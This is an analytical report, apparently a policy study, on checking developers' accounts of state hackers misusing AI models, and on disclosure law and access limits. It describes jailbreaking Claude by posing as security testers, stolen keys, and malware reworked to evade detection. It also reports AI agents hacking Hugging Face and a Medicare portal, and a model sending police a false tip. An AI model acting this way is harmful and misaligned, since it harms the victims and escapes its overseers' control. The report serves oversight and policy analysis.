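One part of the GTG-20006 case has substantial support from outside Anthropic. On 23 July 2026, the security company ReliaQuest described hackers who redirected travellers on hotel and conference Wi-Fi to fake Microsoft sign-in pages. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published eight days later, covers the same campaign and attributes it to a group called Storm-2945. Anthropic's report, published in September, refers readers to Microsoft's work on the method GTG-20006 used.

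Microsoft listed a dozen indicators, with the date it first saw each one, and gave customers searches to run on their own records. It warned that unrelated hackers could set off some of its alerts. Anthropic also published indicators, so outsiders can compare the two lists. A server or file on both lists would be stronger evidence linking GTG-20006 to Storm-2945 than a similarity in their methods.

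#### The method

Microsoft's report confirms the method Anthropic described in considerable detail. Both companies describe hackers who controlled where hotel guests' traffic went and used fake prompts to get malware onto the guests' devices. They also describe phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process for cloud email, after which the hackers registered their own devices with the victim's organisation. The main program in Microsoft's report posed as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of GTG-20006's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". These may well be the same program, although neither company says so.

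The accounts also complement each other. Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks, but it had noticed that many of the affected venues used similar equipment and management systems. It suspected that the hackers had access to services the venues shared. Anthropic later reported that GTG-20006 had broken into hotel Wi-Fi companies, which would explain the pattern.

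ReliaQuest thought the hackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, but Anthropic says they were especially interested in people connected with Ukraine. The companies may disagree because they could see different evidence. A hijacked network affects every guest who connects to it, so an investigator would need something like the hackers' own records to learn which guests they chose to pursue.

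#### The actor

CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* notes that ReliaQuest had not gone as far as naming a known group. Microsoft called Storm-2945 a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, the group linked to Russia's SVR. Microsoft cited technical similarities to another of the group's sub-clusters, how the hackers copied email, their use of messaging apps to approach people, and their choice of victims. It had been tracking that other sub-cluster's phishing throughout 2025, so much of this evidence probably came from its own earlier work rather than from Claude accounts.

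The method alone would not have identified the group. Microsoft attributed the hotel campaign to Storm-2945, but saw some similarities to an operation by Forest Blizzard that it had disclosed in April 2026. Microsoft links Forest Blizzard to Russian military intelligence. An outsider can therefore be more confident that the hackers were Russian than that they worked for the SVR.

Anthropic's attribution is weaker corroboration than an independent one would be, because Anthropic presents it as consistent with earlier public reporting, including Microsoft's. If Anthropic took its attribution from Microsoft, the two reports should count as one attribution. Anthropic does add some evidence of its own, including a Russian-speaking operator and a long list of Ukrainian targets.

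#### AI's part

Microsoft says it observed Storm-2945 using AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations. Microsoft does not name a model, define the portion or describe how people and AI divided the work.

Microsoft's most specific evidence comes from a program that stole passwords. The code had a consistent style and full comments, which suggested to Microsoft that the programmer might have used AI. Some of the comments referred to Microsoft's own detections. Microsoft also observed the hackers quickly revising another program. Both findings would fit Anthropic's description of agents rebuilding malware after a security product caught it. But a careful human programmer could have produced the same evidence.

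Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their collaboration during the investigation but did not say what they had contributed. If Anthropic told Microsoft that the hackers were using Claude, Microsoft's statement about AI partly repeats Anthropic's claim. OpenAI's involvement could mean that the group used its models too, or only that OpenAI looked for the group and found nothing.

Microsoft confirms the method, gives good support for Anthropic's identification of the actor, and gives modest support for the use of AI. It does not confirm that Claude did the particular jobs Anthropic describes. Its report also does not cover the stolen drone designs or the North African identity records, so the claims about those thefts still rest on Anthropic's word.

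### Why repetition is not confirmation

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists GTG-1002 as C0062. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, matches the operation to 26 techniques and sub-techniques, from scanning networks to creating a hidden account. It does not appear to be outside confirmation of Anthropic's account. MITRE cites the same single source for all 26, and the details follow Anthropic's account so closely that the source is almost certainly Anthropic's own report. MITRE cites a second source only in the opening summary, which also contains no new evidence.

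MITRE's entry describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which is more cautious than Anthropic's description of the group as Chinese state-sponsored. The entry puts Anthropic's claims into a common vocabulary, and security teams can check which of the listed techniques their defences would catch. However, it gives no sign that MITRE examined a victim's network or Anthropic's records.

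Suppose a reader thinks a developer's claim is as likely to be true as false, and an investigator with separate evidence would be four times as likely to report the claim if it were true as if it were false. One such report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the claim is true. A second investigator's report, based on different evidence, raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. An article that only summarises the first report would appear whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many such articles the reader finds.

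Microsoft's and Anthropic's reports on the hotel campaign fall between these two cases because the companies had some separate evidence and some shared evidence. ReliaQuest's report further supports the claims about the method, but not the claims about who was responsible, because ReliaQuest named nobody.

Logan Graham's testimony to Congress about GTG-1002 repeated the findings of Anthropic's own investigation, so it does little to rule out an honest mistake in them. It does make deliberate invention less likely, because knowingly lying to a congressional committee can be a crime.

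### What governments can add

Government statements are especially valuable for checking a developer's claim that a state was behind an operation, because a government may have intercepted messages or informants that no company has. It can also seize servers and question suspects. But an agency may lose a source if it explains how it knows something, so governments often publish a conclusion with little of the evidence. Outsiders then have to judge the agency's record and motives, much as they do with a developer.

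A government statement can support a developer's report only on the points it covers. The US and UK have attributed Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, but that does not show that the group carried out the 2026 hotel campaign. Microsoft made that link. Martin reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform hacking within months. That was a forecast about AI in general, so it cannot confirm a developer's account of one operation.

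CERT-UA's report on the PROMPTSTEAL malware is a better example of useful government evidence. The Ukrainian agency also described the malware and linked it to APT28 with moderate confidence. CERT-UA is a state body in a country at war with Russia, so it is not a neutral source on who was responsible, but analysts can check its description of the malware against the program itself.

Government statements may also rely on information from the developers. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. If a government later describes one of the same cases, readers would need to know whether it had its own evidence.

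### What developers have reason to withhold

The logs that would settle most questions about AI's role are among the hardest records to publish. When an agent steals a mailbox, some of the stolen email passes through the developer's servers and is logged with the hacker's instructions. Releasing the log for GTG-20006 could expose the victims a second time. When hackers use stolen API keys, the log may also contain prompts from the keys' owners.

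Victims have further reasons to stay silent. A company may still be repairing its systems or preparing for lawsuits, and a defence ministry may not want an enemy to learn how much it knows about a break-in. A developer that named victims might also make future victims less willing to help it.

Publishing some details would also help attackers. A prompt that got past Claude's safeguards might work again, and other hackers would learn what to avoid from a description of how the developer spotted an account. In the GTG-10007 case, naming the security product before its maker had fixed the flaws would encourage others to look for them.

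Attribution evidence can come from partners in confidence, which may be why Anthropic's Jacob Klein held back some of the evidence about GTG-1002. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar argument about the company's safety work in general. Some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic wants outside evaluators to study it and publish their conclusions.

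Developers have good reasons to withhold prompts and victims' names, but those reasons do not justify every omission. Anthropic could publish most of the figures missing from its GTG-1002 report, such as Claude's error rate, without endangering anyone. It probably also has less reason now to keep GTG-1002's indicators of compromise private, because hackers tend to abandon servers once investigators know about them.

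### Access for independent reviewers

A reviewer working inside the company could check records that the company cannot publish. For GTG-1002, the reviewer could take a random sample of actions and record whether a person, the group's framework or Claude decided on each one. With a sample of 400, the reviewer could estimate a share near 85% to within about 3.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The reviewer could also compare Claude's claims of success with the tool results to see how many break-ins were real.

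Letting outsiders examine Claude's records would be the best available check on what the AI did in an operation. It would help less with attribution, because the records may contain nothing that identifies the hackers' employer.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. It is unclear whether those evaluators are allowed to look at misuse cases.

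Anthropic's main partner is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR will publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

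Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to allow for misuse cases without clearly including them. A hacking campaign run through Claude could count as an "incident", but the recent incidents that had increased demand for independent checks involved AI agents acting outside their instructions. Anthropic also encourages its staff to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend).

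If METR did review such a report, it might not be able to publish much of the evidence. Anthropic can require it to remove certain categories of information, including customer data, which could cover many of the prompts. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information, so readers could at least learn of a dispute.

OpenAI chose four organisations for its pilot: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the subject as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Safeguards and monitoring could include the systems that catch hackers, but two of the evaluators have published narrower assignments, neither of which involves checking misuse cases.

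Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

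OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The same term would be valuable in a review of misuse cases. For example, a reviewer of GTG-1002 could report that Anthropic had shown it the prompts but not the evidence for attribution, and readers would know which of the four claims the review had tested.

Such a review would need different skills from those in the current pilots. People who study deception in models may have little experience tracing an intrusion or judging whether a stolen password worked. A team with both a model evaluator and a network breach investigator would be better suited.

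### What developers gain and lose by publishing

Publishing a misuse case brings a developer attention and shows customers that it monitors its platform. It can also strengthen the company's arguments for particular laws, and a dramatic case advertises the model's capabilities. But the developer has to admit that its product helped hackers, and its account may give victims material for a lawsuit. Customers whose stolen keys paid for an attack might also reasonably ask why nobody noticed sooner.

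These pressures probably affect which cases a company publishes and how it describes them more than they lead it to invent cases. Inventing a campaign would be risky because staff, partners and government contacts could expose it. Choosing an impressive case or quoting an ambiguous percentage is much less risky.

David Agranovich, the Google security specialist, expected some coverage of Anthropic's September report to focus on the misuse without mentioning that the public knew about it only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote, according to Martin. Google publishes such reports too, so he has an interest in having them received well, but his argument is sound. A developer that never looks for state hackers will have no embarrassing cases to report, and critics who treat every disclosure as a scandal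 give developers more reason not to look.

Readers can trust a developer's statements somewhat more when they make the developer look bad, but an admission can also serve a company's interests. For example, admitting that Claude produced false findings was embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also let the company point to an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The companies that corroborate a report also have interests. Microsoft sells security products, and its account of the hotel campaign lists the products that detect it. But its customers can test much of that account on their own networks instead of trusting Microsoft.

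### Grades for four cases

The grades in the table measure outside support for each claim, not the probability that the claim is true. "Strong" means at least two parties with largely separate evidence support the claim, or outsiders can check it directly. "Partial" means the outside evidence covers only some of the claim or may not be independent. "Single source" means the claim depends on one company's unpublished evidence.

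| Claim | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | UTA0388 | PROMPTSTEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation happened | **Single source.** Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators. | **Strong for the hotel campaign**, which ReliaQuest and Microsoft also found. **Single source for the rest.** | **Strong.** Proofpoint and Volexity both studied the phishing and malware. | **Strong.** Google and CERT-UA both reported the malware. |
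| AI did the stated part | **Single source.** Only Anthropic has the prompts, and it has not published how it calculated Claude's share. | **Partial.** Microsoft saw extensive AI use but named no model, and it had worked with Anthropic. | **Partial.** Volexity suspected automation and OpenAI found related accounts, but nobody traced a ChatGPT answer to a target. | **Strong.** Analysts can find the requests to the model in the program. |
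| The named state was behind it | **Single source.** Anthropic cites overlaps with known groups but has not published them. | **Partial.** Microsoft gives its own reasons for naming Midnight Blizzard, but only for the hotel campaign. | **Partial.** Several firms saw work that served Chinese interests, but they shared evidence and identified no employer. | **Partial.** Google and CERT-UA both name APT28, but their evidence may overlap. |
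| The stated harm followed | **Single source.** Anthropic says it validated a handful of break-ins but not how. | **Partial.** Microsoft found many compromised Wi-Fi networks. The drone and identity-record thefts depend on Anthropic. | **Not graded.** OpenAI did not claim that the ChatGPT users had stolen anything. | **Not graded.** Google did not report how many computers it infected or what the hackers obtained. |

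## Disclosure duties and limits on access to models

Outsiders know about GTG-1002 because Anthropic chose to publish a report, and Anthropic also chose to leave out much of what they cannot check. A law could take some of these decisions away from developers. Several laws already require developers to report dangerous incidents, but legislators wrote them mainly for disasters and for models that escape their developers' control, and neither category fits a model that follows a spy's instructions well.

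### Would Anthropic have had to report GTG-1002?

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, told the authorities and some victims, and published its findings about two months after detection. The European Union's AI Act was partly in force at the time, but none of the American rules discussed below was, so applying them to this case is hypothetical.

#### California's SB 53

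California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, and the law took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

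GTG-1002 would almost certainly not have qualified as a critical safety incident under the law. Two of the law's four kinds of incident require a death or injury after a theft of the model's parameters or a loss of control over the model. The hackers in this case deceived the model, but the kind of incident that involves deception is one in which a model deceives its own developer.

That leaves harm from a "catastrophic risk". A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight" and it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property losses. GTG-1002's operators made several critical decisions in each operation, and nobody has reported losses on that scale. The law counts intangible property, so stolen trade secrets might count towards the $1 billion, although the victims would still have their own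 copies.

The oversight condition could exclude some espionage attacks from the definition, however much damage they do. GTG-20006's attack might not qualify because its operator chose each target and directed Claude inside victims' networks.

California officials have already interpreted the law narrowly. They said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

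#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

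The shorter deadline would probably have made no difference to GTG-1002. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York uses essentially the same definition of an incident as California, as does an Illinois law that takes effect at the same time. Under a broader definition, Anthropic would have had to report by the third day of its ten-day investigation, while it was still finding accounts. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen after the investigation ended.

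#### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, and Anthropic's report does not specify which Claude models the group used. Anthropic has signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how developers can meet the duty and gives them five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

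It is debatable whether GTG-1002's campaign was a serious incident under the Act. Fischer and Presta list the harms in the Act's definition as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The group stole account details, which might count as an infringement of data protection rights if any of the victims were European. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission also includes cybersecurity breaches, but this could mean breaches anywhere or only attacks on the developer and its model.

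Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether even the Hugging Face hack was reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was, but that future incidents may not be, while Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it. OpenAI reported the hack anyway, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may settle how much a report has to contain. Anthropic has not said whether the AI Office was among the authorities it told about GTG-1002.

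#### The White House Accord and the federal task force

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord created no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

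The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors, and dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026) reports that they also promised to produce a roadmap by the end of the year for controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An auditor could have asked why Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002, but none of the four layers requires a company to report misuse to anyone outside it.

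The administration's AI task force went further in October by telling developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. It is building a system for them to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The GTG-1002 operators got Claude to take part by posing as security testers, a kind of jailbreak, so the system might well cover their case. The task force's 120 days run until 12 February 2027, and it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

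Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the guidance excludes actions directed mainly by an adversary. It therefore does not cover GTG-1002.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives a report, and how fast | Would it have covered GTG-1002? |
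|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with extra time for older models | AI Office; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | Probably not |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nobody outside the company | No |
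| Federal task force's reporting system | Not finished | Federal government; "immediately" | Possibly, as a jailbreak |

### Telling authorities, victims and the public

A confidential report can include prompts, victims' names and evidence about the hackers that would be unsafe to publish, but it leaves the public knowing little. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the legislators who receive them may see redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the state will produce a yearly report containing only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. If SB 53 had covered GTG-1002 and Anthropic had published nothing, outsiders might have learned only that an incident had taken place.

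Victims need information most urgently, because they can change passwords and remove an intruder the day they hear. Yet the duties above require reports to authorities, not victims. Without a duty to warn victims, companies do not always warn them quickly. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta report. That incident involved no spies, but in an espionage case the hackers could have spent the month reading the victim's email.

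Such a duty would need exceptions for cases where the developer cannot identify the target or needs a few days to finish collecting evidence.

Public reports are less urgent, but they let defenders who were not targets learn from the case and let researchers question the developer's account. But compulsory publication could make the reports less useful. Hoefer points out that a report that candidly explains what failed and when engineers knew could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that had to publish everything would therefore probably have its lawyers write the report.

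Leaving disclosure entirely to the companies has not worked well either. The California legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Reporting deadlines also don't speed up detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay between the tip and the notice by days at most. If the duty to report starts only at discovery, developers may even have an incentive not to look, so the duty would work better alongside a requirement to monitor for misuse.

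The case for requiring developers to make confidential reports and warn victims is therefore stronger than the case for requiring them to publish in full. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to publish a short summary some months later, including the number of confirmed victims and how they confirmed them, and to leave detailed case studies voluntary.

### Limits on who can use a model

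Besides reporting attacks after they happen, developers can try to keep state hackers from accessing their models, or at least the most capable ones.

#### Regional bans, stolen keys and resellers

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but GTG-10007's operators, who probably lived in Changsha, used it anyway. A regional ban still has some value, because a developer can close an account for being in the wrong country without first proving that its user is a hacker.

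Stolen access keys are a serious weakness in such bans, because a thief using a key whose owner is in a permitted country looks like a permitted customer. Anthropic describes a criminal supply chain in which thieves collect keys from customers' code, apps and infected computers, brokers sell them, and resellers use each one until its allowance runs out. Attackers used one stolen key for roughly three weeks in attacks on other organisations.

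People who buy model access from resellers can also be victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude but was another model. Its software also stole the buyers' genuine Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

#### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk, but they don't stop someone else from using a key whose owner has already passed them. The criminal group GTG-50020 automated its way through identity verification at exchanges and marketplaces, and hijacked sessions that real people had just verified. Anthropic does not report that the group did this to an AI company, but AI companies' checks could have the same weakness. An intelligence service can also issue its own convincing identity documents.

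Vetted access is a more targeted approach, in which the developer blocks risky hacking requests for most users and relaxes the restrictions for people who can show that they do legitimate security work. This would have made GTG-1002's deception harder, because the group only had to tell Claude that it worked for security firms, and under a vetting scheme a person at Anthropic could have checked that claim.

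Credentials do not prove good intentions, though. One hacker broke into two companies and extorted them, and claimed to have also collected $2,000 and $5,000 from them in "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. I-Soon, which sold stolen data to the Chinese state, was a real security company.

#### Restricted release

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let them find and fix flaws in their software before hackers had a comparable model.

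Limiting a model to fewer users leaves fewer credentials for attackers to steal. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. But Anthropic also found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, so each new partner gives attackers another possible way in. One misuse case involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. It was illicit distillation, the use of a model's answers to train another model, which could carry some of the original model's abilities outside the developer's control.

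Restricting access to models mainly delays attackers, because open-weight models have tended to catch up with the best closed ones within months. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, but much less useful if the fixes take years to reach hospitals and ministries.

#### Sharing information between companies

A hacker banned by one developer can move to another, and one Chinese espionage group had software for switching between models. If developers share account details and server addresses, a ban at one company can lead to bans at others. A company that finds a stolen key can also tell whoever issued it. Anthropic shared indicators from GTG-1002 with other leading developers.

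The drawback is that someone wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every major model, possibly without learning why.

| Limit | Against stolen keys | Against resellers | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional ban | Fails if the owner is in a permitted country | Fails until the developer identifies the reseller | No effect |
| Identity checks | Fail, because the owner has passed them | Make new accounts costlier; stolen ones still work | No effect |
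| Vetted access | Thief needs a vetted customer's key | Vetted customers risk losing their status if they resell | No effect |
| Restricted release | Few keys to steal | Few accounts to resell | Works until open models catch up |
| Information sharing | Helps companies find and cancel keys | Helps link one reseller's accounts across companies | Helps only if a hosting company takes part |

Almost nothing in the table restricts hackers who use open-weight models. A hacker who downloads one needs no account, and no developer can cut off access to the copy. Reporting duties are also of little use. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the memo that accompanied the New York governor's signing of the RAISE Act allows for this by letting a developer's incident report describe the limits of what the developer knows if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model.

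### The dispute over regulation and open models

Shortly after Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report, US Senator Chris Murphy called for making AI regulation an immediate national priority. In reply, Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of manipulating Murphy to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit. LeCun expected the resulting rules to wipe out open-source models.

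Part of this objection is that the reports may be unreliable. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 depends on the company's own evidence, but the wider concern about hackers using AI models no longer does, because Google has found hackers using other companies' models and recovered malware that shows this.

LeCun's prediction about regulation is easier to test. California's SB 53 does not prohibit anyone from publishing a model's parameters. It covers only models trained with computing power above a high threshold, and its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the burden falls mostly on established companies. The law encourages developers of smaller models to report incidents but does not require them to.

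Other proposals would reach further. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require everyone who develops, hosts, deploys or uses AI models to secure the systems they control. OpenAI argues that AI gives defenders a brief advantage. Its proposal could cover some open-weight models, because many people run them through hosting companies. It would also cost a small host proportionally more than it would cost OpenAI, an effect that critics of regulatory capture worry about. Meta, LeCun's employer, had an interest as well, since it had built much of its AI strategy on releasing open-weight models.

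In its GTG-1002 report, Anthropic called for more investment in safeguards, better detection and more sharing of threat information, but not for a law or for limits on open models. It argued that it should keep releasing models that hackers can misuse because the same abilities are crucial for defence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells models, but the argument may still be right.

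The GTG-1002 case is poor evidence for restricting open models, because the group used a closed one. Supporters of restrictions can point out that Anthropic caught the group only because Claude ran on Anthropic's servers. They could also cite PROMPTSTEAL, Russian malware that used an open-weight model from Alibaba against Ukraine. But an American ban on publishing parameters would not bind Alibaba, a Chinese company, or recall copies already downloaded, and it would take American open models away from researchers and defenders. The PROMPTSTEAL case better supports requiring hosting companies to watch for misuse, since the malware reached the model through one.

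People also disagree about whether safeguards need to be binding. Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can be effective, but only if the government and other interested parties are involved. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent failures in AI companies' testing on faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could create a system for reporting incidents.

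Old standards would not have stopped GTG-1002, whose operators used Claude as ordinary customers do and lied about their purpose. The best argument for binding rules is that hackers can choose their supplier. If one developer spends heavily on monitoring and another doesn't, a state group can switch to the second, and the first will have lost customers because of its stricter checks without preventing the attack. Binding rules would narrow this gap in monitoring, but only among companies that a government can regulate.

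### The cost to legitimate researchers

Security testers ask models for much the same help as hackers do, so safeguards inevitably block some testers. In RAND's trial, refusals slowed participants who were doing nothing wrong.

Even an accurate filter can block more security testers than hackers, because there are more testers. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for security work, of whom 100 are hackers and the rest are legitimate testers. A filter that blocks 90% of the hackers and 5% of the testers would stop 90 hackers and 495 testers, so about 85% of the people it blocked would be legitimate users.

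Vetting can reduce the number of people wrongly blocked. If the developer exempted 80% of legitimate users and no hackers passed the vetting, the filter would wrongly block 99 people instead of 495. Those 99 would probably include many students, independent researchers and people in countries where the developer does not sell its models. These groups are the least able to prove who they are, and some of them maintain open-source software that much larger organisations depend on.

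## State responsibility and governments' own use of AI for hacking

International law binds the governments that state hackers work for, while rules on AI developers do not. But international law has few rules on spying, and no state has yet taken another to an international court over a cyber operation, according to Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute. The United States, whose companies publish most of the reports, is also buying AI for its own hackers.

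### Three meanings of "weaponisation"

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called the weaponisation of AI models concerning, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. "Weaponisation" can mean at least three things, and developers' reports are good evidence for only one.

| Meaning | Example | Who can usually reveal it |
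|---|---|---|
| A state misuses a commercial model against the developer's terms | GTG-1002's use of Claude | The developer, from account records |
| A state builds tools on an open-weight model | PROMPTSTEAL's requests to Qwen2.5-Coder | Victims, malware analysts and hosting companies |
| A state buys or develops AI for its own operations | US Cyber Command's AI programmes | Journalists, from budgets, contracts and officials |

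CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only because the group used Anthropic's own platform.

The categories can overlap. A military that builds its own hacking system may start from an open-weight model, and a contractor may use a commercial model with the developer's permission for one job and without it for another.

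### American plans and contracts

In 2026, Cyber Command, the US military's hacking and network defence organisation, received dedicated funding for AI programmes for the first time. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), it is testing commercial AI and building systems that let operators switch between models, including foreign ones. Its first AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations.

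Some of the money goes to specialist companies such as Twenty, a startup that uses AI to help military hackers break into networks faster. Its staff include former military hackers, and it signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). Its chief executive told The Next Web that the company was founded "to industrialize cyber warfare". By June 2026 investors valued it at $1 billion, according to Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026).

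The Pentagon has also talked to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks to identify targets for a future conflict, according to a news report summarised in OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that allow it to use their models on classified systems, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. Those agreements cover much more than hacking, so they do not show that the Pentagon is using any particular model for it.

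#### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The most specific claims concern the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 2026) cited two sources who said the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview. The agency's purpose was unclear, but most other organisations with access were using the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

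In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos for offensive work, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers placed inside the agency to adapt it. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims*, the newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks but did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations. The report is reasonable evidence that the NSA was preparing to use the model for hacking, but much weaker evidence that the agency has already used it to break into a foreign network.

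Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA also has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, so its access to a model does not necessarily mean offensive use.

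Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon throughout this period. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had wanted to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Neither restriction concerns breaking into foreign networks. If the *Financial Times* is right about the engineers, Anthropic objects to some government uses of Claude but not to all offensive hacking.

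In November 2025, staff from the Netherlands Defence Academy and the US Army Cyber Institute organised a workshop on the law governing AI in military cyber operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026).

### The rules that apply to states

#### The UN's voluntary norms

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through computers. The experts also wrote that states must not use proxies, meaning non-state groups that act for them, to commit such acts.

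The norms are not legally binding. They also depend on the phrase "internationally wrongful", so they do not prohibit state hacking that other law allows. Another norm concerns operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure. Mapping a power grid to prepare for a war would not breach it, but using the map to cause a blackout might.

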